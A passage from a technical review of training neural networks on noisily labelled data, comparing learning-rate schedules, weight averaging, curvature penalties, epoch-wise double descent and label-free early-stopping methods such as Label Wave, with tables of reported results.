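Tanaka and colleagues also trained for 600 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.2 and dividing it by ten after epochs 200 and 400. While the rate was high, noisier labels led to a clearly higher training loss, so the network was not fitting the errors. By the end, the loss was close to zero even at a nominal noise rate of 90%. The actual noise rate was about 81%, because they drew the replacement labels from all ten classes, including the true one.

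Their shorter runs, which measured the loss of accuracy, lasted 120 epochs, with learning-rate cuts after epochs 40 and 80. The table gives averages over five runs, with nominal noise rates converted to actual ones. The "best" test accuracy is the test accuracy at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy.

| Wrong labels (ρ) | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Correct training labels | Training images given their true class at the end |
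|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 9% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 91% | 91.1% |
| 27% | 88.4% | 72.2% | 73% | 74.6% |
| 45% | 85.0% | 55.3% | 55% | 57.6% |
| 63% | 78.4% | 36.6% | 37% | 39.6% |
| 81% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 19% | 21.7% |

By the end of training, the networks' predictions on the training images were hardly more accurate than the labels. At ρ = 0.45, assuming the network fitted every clean label, it predicted the true class for only about 6% of the mislabelled images. Class-dependent noise had a similar effect. Tanaka and colleagues gave 40% of the images in five of the ten classes the label of a similar class, which made about 20% of all labels wrong. Test accuracy peaked at 87.1% and fell to 75.7% by the end.

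Test accuracy began to fall at around epoch 40, when the learning rate first dropped. The timing suggests that the decay caused the fall, and the run with a constant rate of 0.2 supports this, since it lasted just as long without a comparable decline.

### Sharp decay

Kang and colleagues nevertheless recommend reducing the rate, because a network trained at a high rate throughout does not fit the clean examples well enough. Their schedule holds the rate at 0.1 until the training loss stops improving, cuts it to 1% of its initial value in a single step, and makes a second large cut a few epochs later. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, this schedule gave better test accuracy than starting a gradual cosine decay at the same point. The network also ended in a flatter region of the loss.

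They suggest that the sudden cut lets the network escape poor, sharp minima. This is hard to reconcile with the stability limit, since a lower rate lets SGD settle in sharper minima. A simpler explanation is that the time spent at the low rate may be long enough for the random fluctuations in the weights to die down, but too short for the network to memorise many wrong labels. Five epochs at 0.001, for example, add only 0.005 to the sum of the learning rates, as much as a twentieth of an epoch at 0.1. A gradual decay spends much longer at intermediate rates, where the fluctuations are already weaker but the weights can still move a long way.

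Kang and colleagues also measured how much sharp decay contributes to a recipe that combines it with data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights as the final model. Test accuracy on the same noisy dataset was as follows.

| Sharp decay | Augmentation | Weight averaging | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 31.76% |
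| Yes | No | No | 41.15% |
| No | Yes | No | 36.82% |
| No | No | Yes | 40.02% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 45.05% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 44.14% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 43.09% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 47.82% |

Sharp decay alone adds 9.4 percentage points and weight averaging alone adds 8.3, but together they add only 12.4. This suggests that both work partly by removing the fluctuations caused by a high learning rate without giving the network time to fit the wrong labels.

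### Decay or duration?

When a network memorises wrong labels late in a decaying schedule, the cause could be the lower rate or simply the extra training. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, separated the two. They averaged the weights with the rule

w̄ ← αw̄ + (1 − α)w

where w stands for the current weights, w̄ for their average and α for a number just below 1. They updated the average every 16 steps. With α = 0.998, it mainly reflects the last 8,000 steps, or about 20 epochs on CIFAR-100. The average has no effect on training itself, so it shows what a settled network would look like while the rate is still high.

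A 34-layer residual network was trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 images with labels from human annotators. About 40% of the labels were wrong. After a short warmup, the learning rate followed a cosine schedule. The averaged model was most accurate at around epoch 100, when the learning rate was about 0.4, and then lost almost ten percentage points of accuracy as the rate fell.

To find the cause of the overfitting, Morales-Brotons and colleagues ran a separate test with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 with 40% label noise. After the epoch at which the averaged model was best, one run continued the cosine decay of the learning rate and the other kept the rate constant. Test accuracy fell only in the run with the decaying rate, so they concluded that the decay, rather than continued training, had caused the overfitting.

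In a linear model, where fitting depends on the sum of the learning rates, the constant run should have fitted more of the noise. With 100 epochs left and a rate of 0.4, holding the rate constant adds 40 to that sum, while completing the cosine decay adds only about 15. Yet only the cosine run overfitted. This is the clearest evidence that a high rate protects a network in a way that slow learning or a short run does not. But it comes from one network, one dataset and one noise rate, and it doesn't show that the protection would last indefinitely.

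Morales-Brotons and colleagues also compared how many wrong labels the averaged and ordinary SGD weights had memorised when they reached the same accuracy on the clean training examples. In the 34-layer network, the averaged weights reached 90% accuracy on these examples at epoch 99, with 28.8% of the wrong labels memorised. The ordinary weights reached that accuracy at epoch 142, with 68.2% memorised.

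The difference probably arises because ordinary SGD needs a lower learning rate to settle. At epoch 99, fluctuations still kept its accuracy on clean examples below 90%. By epoch 142, the schedule had reduced the rate to roughly 0.16, which let the weights settle but also let them fit the wrong labels. Averaging gives the benefit of settling without lowering the rate. It does not prevent memorisation once the rate falls, and by the end of training both the averaged and the ordinary weights had memorised all the wrong labels.

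The results also suggest that noisier labels favour a higher final rate. With the original CIFAR-100 labels, the averaged weights of an 18-layer network performed best at around epoch 150, when the rate was about 15% of its peak. With the annotators' labels, the 34-layer network performed best when the rate was still about half its peak. The comparison is rough because the networks differ.

### A penalty that imitates a high rate

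If a high rate works by keeping the network out of sharply curved regions, an explicit penalty on curvature should protect a network even at a low rate. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2021), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, tested a penalty of this kind. It is based on the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the total curvature of the loss:

Tr(F) = E ‖∇ℓ(x, ŷ)‖²

Here x is a training input and ŷ is a label sampled from the network's predicted probabilities, so the given label is not used. In practice, they penalised the squared length of each batch's average gradient, computed with these sampled labels, because it takes less compute than the trace and closely follows it.

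The first experiments used the original labels and learning rates 10 to 30 times below the best one. The trace rose sharply early in training, and final test accuracy was up to nine percentage points lower, although almost all the networks fitted the training data nearly perfectly. Adding the penalty closed the gap. On CIFAR-100, a VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, scored 45.86% at the best rate, 36.86% at the low rate without the penalty and 49.87% with it. The penalty was much less effective when it was introduced late in training.

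Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the trace at every update of a small network on CIFAR-10 to check whether a high-rate run passes through the same sharply curved regions as a low-rate run, only faster. The high-rate run never reached the low-rate run's peak trace, even for a single step, so the two runs took different paths.

They then replaced 25% or 50% of the CIFAR-100 labels with random ones. For comparison, they tested mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

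| Random labels | Network | No penalty | Fisher penalty | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | VGG-11 | 41.74% | 60.18% | 52.31% |
| 25% | ResNet-52 | 53.30% | 58.31% | 61.61% |
| 50% | VGG-11 | 30.05% | 51.33% | 39.15% |
| 50% | ResNet-52 | 43.35% | 47.99% | 51.71% |

All these scores come from the best epoch, so the penalty improved accuracy beyond what early stopping alone achieved. At the same accuracy on clean training examples, networks with the penalty had fitted fewer of the wrong labels. Early in training a network's predictions are close to random, so labels drawn from them resemble random wrong labels. Penalising gradients computed with such labels should therefore slow the fitting of mislabelled examples in particular. A penalty using labels drawn uniformly from all classes performed about as well, which supports this explanation.

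The penalty also slowed the learning of clean examples. With 25% random labels, the VGG-11's final accuracy on clean training examples fell from 99.79% to 79.52%. Jastrzębski and colleagues warn that the penalty could cause underfitting if the learning rate is very low.

These results support the idea that a high learning rate protects networks through its effect on curvature and gradients. But the link to label noise is indirect, because the experiments with wrong labels varied the penalty rather than the rate. Smith and colleagues attribute the benefit of a high rate to an implicit penalty on the gradients of the given labels, but Jastrzębski and colleagues found that adding this penalty explicitly did not always close the gap between low and high rates. They argue that instability early in training is essential.

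### Evidence for lower rates

The main evidence for lower learning rates comes from Rolnick and colleagues, who kept a fixed set of clean examples and added α randomly labelled examples for each clean one. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with AdaDelta, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The best learning rate was 1 without noise, but training at that rate became unstable once noise was added, and the best rate fell as α rose.

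They explain this through the effective batch size. Suppose α = 10 and a batch holds 128 images. On average, about 12 images have labels guaranteed to be right, and the other 116 have random labels spread evenly over the ten classes. The random labels mostly cancel because they pull the predictions towards every class equally. The consistent signal therefore comes from only about 12 images, as if the batch were much smaller. The random labels that don't cancel add noise to the update. Smaller batches usually need lower learning rates, so noisier labels should need them too.

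In an infinitely large batch, the random labels would cancel completely. If there are m classes and p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, the loss for an image is then proportional to

−log p_true − (α/m) Σ log p_k

The second term is smallest when all classes have the same probability, so it makes the network less confident, but the true class still gets the highest probability. For α = 10 and ten classes, the loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of about 18% and each other class about 9%.

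Rolnick and colleagues trained a two-layer convolutional network on MNIST with this loss to imitate infinite batches, and its accuracy did not fall as α rose. With actual random labels, accuracy did fall, but it fell less with larger batches, for batch sizes from 32 to 256. They therefore recommend larger batches and learning rates scaled to the effective batch size.

However, the experiment with infinite batches changes more than the batch size. The modified loss replaces the separate random labels with their average, so the network has no individual wrong labels to memorise. Accuracy might hold up because the updates are less noisy, because memorisation is impossible, or for both reasons.

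Ou and Zhang also found that a low learning rate could protect a network from label noise in their MNIST runs, which used cross-entropy and constant rates. Their explanation, which does not involve batch size, is that a low rate slows the learning of clean examples, so training can end before the mislabelled ones become the main influence on the weights.

Such protection is only temporary, and Tanaka and colleagues' run at 0.02 is consistent with this. Its test accuracy was high at first, but over 120 epochs the network memorised many wrong labels. Raising the rate also made Ou and Zhang's network robust, so their results do not favour low rates in general.

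### How far the results can be reconciled

The choice of optimiser makes it hard to compare the rates directly. AdaDelta rescales each step according to the sizes of recent gradients and updates, so a rate of 0.1 is not equivalent to 0.1 in SGD. But this cannot explain the whole conflict, because Ou and Zhang used SGD with momentum and found that both high and low rates could help.

The best learning rate might also fall partly because the dataset grows. Corrupting existing labels, as Tanaka and colleagues did, leaves the dataset the same size, but adding ten random labels for every clean one makes it 11 times as large. On CIFAR-10, this raises the number of updates per epoch from 391 to almost 4,300. If the number of epochs stays the same, the weights can move much further in total at any given rate, and a lower rate could compensate for this.

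The added examples also limit what the network can memorise. Rolnick and colleagues used each image once with its correct label and repeatedly with random ones. At α = 10, an image has 11 labels, of which two are correct on average. The network gives only one prediction per image, so it cannot fit contradictory labels, and their disagreement keeps disturbing the weights throughout training. A lower rate can help here as it does in single-pass training, by averaging the estimate over more labels.

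One of their tests weakens this explanation. They started with 2,500 clean MNIST images and added random labels either to copies of those images or to new ones. Accuracy was almost identical, so their networks can tolerate noise without contradictory labels on the same image. But the test didn't compare the best learning rates, so it doesn't rule out an effect on them.

The effective-batch-size argument and the evidence for high rates could both be correct if they apply to different problems. Label noise makes the updates more erratic, and a lower rate helps if that is the main problem. If the network trains for many epochs on one fixed label per image, the main problem is memorisation, and some disturbance from a higher rate is useful. Too much disturbance still prevents learning, so the highest rate is not necessarily the best.

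Tanaka and colleagues' own label-correction method shows this balance. The network trains on the given labels for 70 epochs and then starts replacing them with its own predictions, so any wrong label it has memorised by then is likely to remain. As the nominal noise rate rose from zero to 90%, the best learning rate rose from 0.01 to 0.12, the opposite of what Rolnick and colleagues found. At 70% nominal noise, validation accuracy was 79.5% with a learning rate of 0.005, 85.5% with 0.08 and 83.8% with 0.2. At 30%, accuracy with a rate of 0.005 was only about two percentage points below the best.

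The results on batch size are hard to reconcile. Larger batches made Rolnick and colleagues' networks more robust to label noise, but they should also weaken the implicit regularisation of SGD. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that large batches, like low learning rates, led to high curvature early in training and worse results on new data. In Liu and Lu's modular addition experiments, where each batch was the whole training set, the networks began fitting wrong labels before right ones. Small tasks, short runs and differences in noise could each explain part of the disagreement, but none of these experiments varied batch size, learning rate and training time together while tracking mislabelled examples.

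It is also unclear why a low rate protected a network on MNIST while a rate of 0.001 sped up memorisation on CIFAR-100. Perhaps 0.001 falls in the harmful intermediate range for the harder dataset, and only a lower rate would delay memorisation. At that lower rate, a network might learn too little from the clean examples in any reasonable number of epochs. Training at constant rates across a much wider range, with each run long enough to reveal late memorisation, would test this.

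The evidence for high rates comes mainly from convolutional networks trained with SGD. Kang and colleagues list transformers as an open question for their recipe. Adaptive optimisers also change the size of the steps even when the nominal rate is constant. Liu and Lu found that larger networks trained with one such optimiser, AdamW, memorised wrong labels faster, but they used full batches and an arithmetic task, so their result is weak evidence about ordinary training. A rate that protects an image network under SGD is therefore not a reliable guide for a transformer trained with AdamW.

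## Experiments on when to stop

Most networks lose accuracy as they memorise wrong labels, so stopping training earlier helps. For example, when Tanaka and colleagues trained a network with 45% wrong labels, its test accuracy fell from 85.0% to 55.3%. But accuracy sometimes recovers after a fall, and some large networks reach their best accuracy only after fitting every random label. Where stopping early does help, the practitioner still has to find a good epoch to stop at, usually without clean labels to check against.

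### Test error that falls twice

In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. A rule that ends training after a few epochs without improvement will usually stop during the rise and select the model saved at the first minimum. If the second minimum is lower, training longer would have produced a better model.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, measured how double descent depends on the amount of label noise. They trained ResNet-18 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% noisy labels, and averaged ten runs for each combination of width and noise level. Networks of half the standard width or less showed little or no double descent. In the standard network and a wider one, test error fell throughout training when the labels were clean. Once about 2.5% of the labels were noisy, test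 error fell, rose and fell again, although at that noise level the rise was hardly larger than the random variation between epochs.

Training to the end gave the lowest error at 2.5% to 5% noisy labels in the standard network, and at 2.5% to 7.5% in the wider one. At 10%, both networks still showed double descent, but the first low point in error was lower than the second, so early stopping was better. Early stopping was worse than training to the end only in a narrow band of light noise. Carefully labelled datasets may well fall in that band, but most of the estimates for real datasets in the survey by Song and colleagues (8.0% to 38.5%) are above it. The exact limits probably differ for other networks and datasets. Toner and Storkey give a similar warning about noise rates near 5%, where they recommend a long patience.

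### Why the error can fall again

Nakkiran and colleagues, who described the pattern in *Deep Double Descent* (2019), suggested that training a model for longer has an effect similar to making it larger. Test error would then peak when the network has trained just long enough to fit all its examples, and fall with further training. Heckel and Yilmaz, in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020), instead attribute double descent to parts of a model learning at different speeds.

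Their argument starts from linear regression, where each direction contributes an error of S(1 − u)² + Nu². S is again the strength of the true pattern, N the strength of the noise and u the fitted share. During training, each contribution falls while the model learns the pattern, then rises while it fits the noise, which is a bias-variance tradeoff. If two directions reach their minima at very different times, the total error can have two low points.

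Suppose S = 1 in a steep direction with curvature 1, S = 2 in a shallow direction with curvature 0.01, and N = 1 in both. At a learning rate of 0.1, the errors change as follows.

| Steps | Steep direction | Shallow direction | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 2.47 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 1.85 | 2.82 |
| 1,100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

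A rule with low patience would stop near step 7 and miss the much lower error at step 1,100. The error could be lower than at either point if the shallow direction had a learning rate about 145 times higher. Both directions would then reach their minima at step 7, where the total error would be 1.17.

In a neural network, layers play the role of directions. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and found that its last layer learned faster than the others. Lowering only that layer's learning rate removed the double descent and reduced the lowest test error. In a ResNet-18, they removed double descent by lowering the learning rate for the later half of the layers.

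Stephenson and Lee propose a related cause of double descent: some features are informative but slow to learn, and label noise affects them less than it affects the fast ones. To test this, they removed fine detail from the training images by keeping only the 100 largest principal components, which account for 90% of the variation. Double descent disappeared, but test error was higher. Some of that increase may come from the mismatch with the test images, which kept their detail.

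In another test, they took the network at each epoch and replaced its last layer's weights with values from an approximate formula for the weights after unlimited training. This too removed double descent, at noise levels of up to 40%, and it lowered test error whenever there was label noise. Slowing the last layer's training and completing it immediately both remove the mismatch in timing between that layer and the rest. The results also count against the explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues, because these networks still went from fitting few labels to fitting nearly all of them without a second fall in test error.

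### Low learning rates and double descent

A learning rate that is too low can make double descent appear. In *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing*, Dubost, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network to distinguish aeroplanes from ships, using only 300 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them mislabelled. They measured the cross-entropy loss on 300 other images with the same noise. They saw no double descent at the default learning rates of the Adam and Adadelta optimisers, but it gradually appeared as they lowered the rates by successive factors of ten. It disappeared when they used 3,000 training images instead of 300.

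The same effect occurred with recordings of brain activity from patients with epilepsy, where the network had to recognise the half-hour before a seizure. At an Adam learning rate of 10⁻⁹, validation loss showed double descent for six of nine patients.

In a linear model, a lower rate only stretches the same error curve over more epochs, which may explain part of the result. At a high rate, the loss can rise and fall again between two measurements. Dubost and colleagues compared two seizure runs with the same settings and saw double descent when they measured the loss every epoch, but not every 30 epochs. They could not tell whether a higher rate removes double descent or hides it. Early stopping is riskier at a low rate in either case, because the rise lasts for more epochs and is more likely to exhaust the patience.

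Some of their conclusions do not generalise. They saw double descent only when the validation labels were also noisy, but Stephenson and Lee saw it on clean test images. The measure may explain the difference, since cross-entropy heavily penalises confident predictions that disagree with a wrong validation label, even if accuracy is unchanged. Dubost and colleagues also advise ignoring the first low point when it is lower than the second, arguing that the network has probably only memorised its training data by then. This would have been bad advice for the ResNet-18 networks with 10% noisy labels, whose first low point was the better one on 10,000 test images.

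### Networks that do best after fitting every random label

In the image experiments that motivated their kernel theory, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that early stopping barely helped some large networks. Their training set contained 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars from CIFAR-10, and the network had to classify each image as "cat" or "dog". The cats and dogs had correct labels, but each car had one of the two labels at random, so the network could fit the car labels only by memorising them. Those labels were useless for the test set, which consisted of 2,000 new cats and dogs.

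The experiments compared networks of three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trainable weights per training image, or roughly 7,000, 70,000 and 700,000 in total. The designs included a convolutional network with fixed random filters and a trained output layer, networks with two, four and six layers, and residual networks of nominal depth 16 and 28. All except the fixed-filter network were trained for 1,500 epochs on the squared error, using SGD with momentum, batches of 128 and a constant learning rate between 0.005 and 0.02. None used weight decay or data augmentation. The curves average about 30 runs, which had different starting weights and batch orders but the same images and labels.

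The network with fixed filters and the smaller or shallower networks followed the usual pattern, with test error falling and then rising as they fitted the car labels. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had classified every car according to its random label, and their error hardly rose afterwards. The squared error on the training set was still above zero after 1,500 epochs, so these larger networks predicted the labelled class for every training example but did not match the labels' numerical values exactly.

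Constant learning rates and squared error are unusual choices for image classification, so Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also tested a more standard recipe with cross-entropy and random crops and flips. The learning rate rose to 0.05 over a five-epoch warmup, fell to 0.0005 by epoch 400 on a cosine schedule, and stayed there for hundreds more epochs. The five networks, including the compact MobileNetV2, each had about 2.7 million weights, or 440 per image. A further control replaced the cars with randomly labelled cats and dogs.

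| Correctly labelled cats and dogs | Randomly labelled images | Training | Result in the large, deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 1,400 cars | Squared error, constant rate | Best after fitting all random labels; little later loss |
| 4,916 | 1,228 cars | Cross-entropy, cosine decay | Test error levels off near its lowest value |
| 5,600 | 1,400 cats and dogs | Squared error, constant rate | Best after fitting all random labels; some networks then get visibly worse |
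| 4,916 | 1,228 cats and dogs | Cross-entropy, cosine decay | Test error stays near its lowest value |

The result also held with a different optimiser, half the learning rate or batches of 1,024. In tests of a 16-layer residual network, the training set ranged from 1,536 to 9,216 images and the share of randomly labelled cars from 0% to 80%. The network fitted all the random labels in every case, and test error levelled off close to its lowest value. That lowest value varied considerably, so the random labels did some harm by taking the place of useful examples, but fitting them did little further damage.

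These runs complicate the case against learning-rate decay. Decay to a low rate allowed the networks to memorise every random label, as it did for Tanaka and colleagues, but test accuracy did not drop. Memorisation can therefore occur without the loss of accuracy that often accompanies it, as it does in the kernel model.

### Why late losses differ so much

The noise in these experiments was lighter than it appears, because a random label is sometimes right by chance. With two classes, it is right half the time, so only about 10% of all labels were wrong in the control with cats and dogs. With ten classes, a random label is wrong 90% of the time.

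A rough benchmark for the possible loss of accuracy is the case where memorisation spreads completely, so that the network's predictions on new images have the same errors that label noise would add. A two-class network with a clean accuracy of 80% would then fall to 74% at ρ = 0.1. The ten-class network of Tanaka and colleagues, whose best accuracy was 85.0% at ρ = 0.45, would fall to 47.5%. It actually fell to 55.3%, about four-fifths of the possible loss. At ρ = 0.09, their network fell from 91.0% to 87.0%, about half the possible loss. Half the possible loss in the two-class example would be only three percentage points. The visible gaps in some of the cat-and-dog runs may be of this kind.

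Similarity between the mislabelled images and the test images probably matters as well. A car looks little like a cat or a dog, so a network can adjust its predictions for cars without changing them for the animals in the test set. If the mislabelled images are cats and dogs, some test images will resemble them. This fits the later losses in some networks in the squared-error control. The runs with up to 80% random labels used only cars, so they do not show what happens when a large share of the cats and dogs is mislabelled.

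Large networks can still need early stopping when labels are noisy. The standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, more than 200 for each CIFAR-10 training image, yet it did best at the first low point in test error when Stephenson and Lee made 10% of the labels noisy. The 34-layer network of Morales-Brotons and colleagues lost almost ten percentage points of accuracy with about 40% wrong labels on CIFAR-100. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová propose that large, deep networks with competitive accuracy do not benefit from early stopping even when label noise is extensive, but their evidence supports this only for light noise in a two-class task and for random labels on unrelated images. With many classes and heavy noise in the relevant images, stopping can still prevent very large drops in accuracy.

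### Stopping on noisy validation labels

The simplest way to choose an epoch without clean labels is to set aside part of the noisy training data and monitor accuracy on it. Toner and Storkey derived a relation that justifies this for symmetric noise: noisy error = clean error × (1 − cρ/(c − 1)) + ρ. With c = 10 classes and a noise rate of ρ = 0.4, the factor in brackets is 0.56, so a difference of 5 percentage points in clean accuracy shrinks to 2.8 points. The next table compares such differences with the standard error of one measurement on 5,000 validation images, for a network with a clean accuracy of 80%.

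| Noise rate (ρ) | Noisy accuracy | What remains of a 5-point clean difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 5.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.2 | 64.4% | 3.9 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.4 | 48.9% | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.6 | 33.3% | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.8 | 17.8% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |

At ρ = 0.4, a difference of 2.8 points is easy to detect. Even if the two epochs were evaluated on separate sets of 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be only 1.0 point, and on the same images it is smaller because the two models agree on most of them. A one-point difference in clean accuracy shrinks to 0.6 points under noisy labels, which sampling error can easily hide. Noisy validation can distinguish a good epoch from a bad one, but not reliably the best from the second best. At ρ = 0.8, even a five-point difference is hard to detect.

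With other kinds of noise, validation on noisy labels can favour the worse model. Suppose 42% of the labels in each class are flipped to one particular wrong class, its paired class. A model that is right 80% of the time, and whose errors never fall in the paired class, has a noisy accuracy of 0.58 × 80% = 46.4%. A model that is right 70% of the time, and whose errors all fall in the paired class, scores 0.58 × 70% + 0.42 × 30% = 53.2%. Toner and Storkey prove that only uniform, symmetric, class-preserving noise rules out such reversals for every possible set of models.

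They also produced a reversal in practice by using noisy accuracy to choose the depth of a decision tree under 42% pair noise. The chosen depth was 18 percentage points less accurate on clean labels than the best one. When they trained a neural network on the same data, though, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch. They can't fully explain the difference.

The method also worked well for neural networks in their main experiments, which covered ten noisy datasets and six loss functions. They stopped training after ten epochs without improvement and compared noisy validation with clean validation and with no early stopping. In 93% of the settings, noisy validation did at least as well as clean validation or was within the uncertainty of three runs. The results below are accuracies on clean test data after training with cross-entropy.

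| Dataset | Noise | Noisy validation | Clean validation | No stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Symmetric | 88.4% | 88.3% | 34.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Symmetric | 83.2% | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| MNIST | Class-dependent | 95.3% | 95.3% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-dependent | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |

Early stopping with noisy validation labels was better than training for the full run in 75% of the settings. The exceptions include CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, where the full run was better with all six loss functions. With one loss that corrects for the known noise pattern, the full run reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for stopping with noisy validation labels. Clean validation labels raised this only to 85.4%, so noise in the validation labels was not the main problem. A patience of ten epochs was probably too short, so training ended while the network still had useful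 patterns to learn, perhaps including the harder clean examples.

Noisy validation fails once the noise is no longer class-preserving. On MNIST with class-dependent noise, noisy and clean validation gave matching results up to a noise rate of 33% and then diverged. On Fashion-MNIST with symmetric noise, they diverged only at 90%. At the noise rates where they diverged, a wrong class is at least as common as the right one among the labels of some images, so a validation set with the same noise cannot reveal the mistake.

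### Counting changed predictions

Holding out images for validation leaves fewer for training, which can lower test accuracy. Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and held out different shares of the data to choose the stopping point. Test accuracy was 80.3% with 5% held out, 78.9% with 20% and 77.4% with 30%. One remedy is to use validation to choose the number of epochs and then retrain on all the data for that long, but this at least doubles the computation.

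Their own method, Label Wave, needs no validation set. After every epoch t, it counts the training examples whose predicted class ŷ has changed since the previous epoch:

PC(t) = number of examples i with ŷᵢ(t) ≠ ŷᵢ(t − 1)

The count does not use the labels, so it does not matter how many of them are wrong. In typical noisy runs, it falls at first because the network is learning general patterns and its predictions are settling. When the network starts to fit many wrong labels, the count rises. Yuan and colleagues found that this disturbance also affects the clean examples. Soon after the best epoch, the network no longer classified most of them correctly in eight consecutive epochs. Later the count falls again, as the network memorises the labels one by one and its predictions become stable. The lowest count of the whole run may therefore come at the very end, when the network has memorised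 the most, so the method looks for the first low point:

1. Train for one epoch and record the predicted class of every training example.
2. Count the predictions that have changed, and average this count over the last k epochs to smooth out chance variation.
3. If the average is the lowest so far, save the weights and reset the patience counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches its limit, stop and return to the saved weights.

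In the same CIFAR-10 test, Label Wave reached 81.6%, better than any of the validation splits and close to the best epoch's 81.8%. It also came close to the best epoch on a wide range of other data.

| Training data | Label Wave | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric noise | 37.1% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% input-dependent noise | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% input-dependent noise | 20.1% | 20.6% |
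| Clothing1M | 70.1% | 70.6% |
| WebVision (2.4 million web images) | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| NEWS (text classification) | 42.1% | 42.6% |

The two rows with 80% noise show that a stopping rule can select only from the models that training produces. With input-dependent noise at that rate, even the model from the best epoch was barely useful. Combining Label Wave with other defences produced better models to select from. With the early-learning regularisation of Liu and colleagues, for example, accuracy at 40% symmetric noise rose to 90.5%. But holding out 5% of the data for validation gave 90.2% with the same defence, so Label Wave's advantage over a small validation set can be slight.

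The method fails if the count never rises. Yuan and colleagues report that this can happen when there are few or no wrong labels, or when strong regularisation keeps the network from fitting them. They say stopping may be unnecessary in these cases, because test error often keeps falling. However, a user who does not know the noise rate could still stop a run too early because of a chance rise in the count. In the narrow band where the second descent is better, even a genuine rise would lead to the wrong choice.

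Label Wave may also miss the turning point when the learning rate decays. Its standard runs used a constant rate of 0.01. Reducing the rate makes the weights move less in each epoch, so fewer predictions change, whatever the network is learning. If the rate falls just as memorisation begins, the number of changed predictions could keep falling when it would otherwise start to rise. This should be tested directly, since memorisation often speeds up after decay.

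### Stopping layers separately and testing for susceptibility

A single stopping time may work poorly if some layers are more vulnerable to wrong labels than others. Bai and colleagues (2021) argue in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* that later layers are more vulnerable. Their progressive early stopping trains the network long enough to develop good early layers, then fixes those layers and trains the later ones for fewer epochs, one part after another. Their argument fits Heckel and Yilmaz's finding that later layers can learn too fast relative to earlier ones, though Heckel and Yilmaz slowed the later layers down instead of stopping them.

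Progressive early stopping requires a separate stopping time for each part of the network instead of one for the whole network. Toner and Storkey point out that it uses no validation set and trains each part for a preset number of epochs, which leaves open how to choose those numbers without clean labels. The full procedure ends with semi-supervised training, in which the network learns from some images without using their given labels. This stage makes the procedure need more computation than ordinary early stopping, and we cannot tell from a high final accuracy how much of the gain came from stopping the layers separately.

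In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2023) introduced susceptibility, a direct measure of how easily a network memorises. They assign random labels to a small set of unlabelled examples, briefly train a copy of the network on them, and record how much its accuracy on those labels improves. Susceptibility is this improvement averaged over the course of training. A large value means that the network readily fits labels that carry no information. A network that learns hardly anything would also have low susceptibility, so they look for models with both low susceptibility and high training accuracy.

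Like Label Wave, this test needs no clean labels, but it requires extra training steps and measures memorisation instead of test accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's large networks fitted every random label with little or no loss of accuracy on new images. For such networks, high susceptibility might be a reason to distrust the stored labels, but not necessarily to stop training.

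## The cost to correctly labelled examples

Defences against memorisation don't identify which labels are wrong, so they limit how well the network fits every example it is slow to learn. Many of these examples are mislabelled, but others are correctly labelled and unusual, such as a photograph of an ostrich in a class of mostly small birds in trees. A network that never fits the ostrich will probably misclassify other ostriches too, and a rise in average accuracy can hide this underfitting.

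### Why rare examples resemble errors

An image of an ostrich labelled "bird" shares few features with images of other birds, so the network has to fit it largely from its own gradient, as it does a mislabelled image. If the ostrich also looks a little like a deer, training on deer images shifts its prediction towards "deer". Its loss is then high for the same reason as the loss on a deer labelled "bird".

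Early stopping, or a low learning rate with a fixed number of epochs, can end training before the network fits a correctly labelled exception such as the ostrich. A high rate keeps disturbing the precise adjustments needed to fit a single exception, as in the theory of Li, Wei and Ma, and does so whether the label is right or wrong. Explicit penalties can also prevent the network from fitting correctly labelled examples. With 25% random labels, the Fisher penalty of Jastrzębski and colleagues left a fifth of the clean training examples unfitted.

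### When fitting a single example is necessary

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that the most accurate model may have to fit rare examples. The argument treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles, and assumes that a model cannot predict a subpopulation well until it has seen a member of it. In long-tailed data, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a substantial share of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation.

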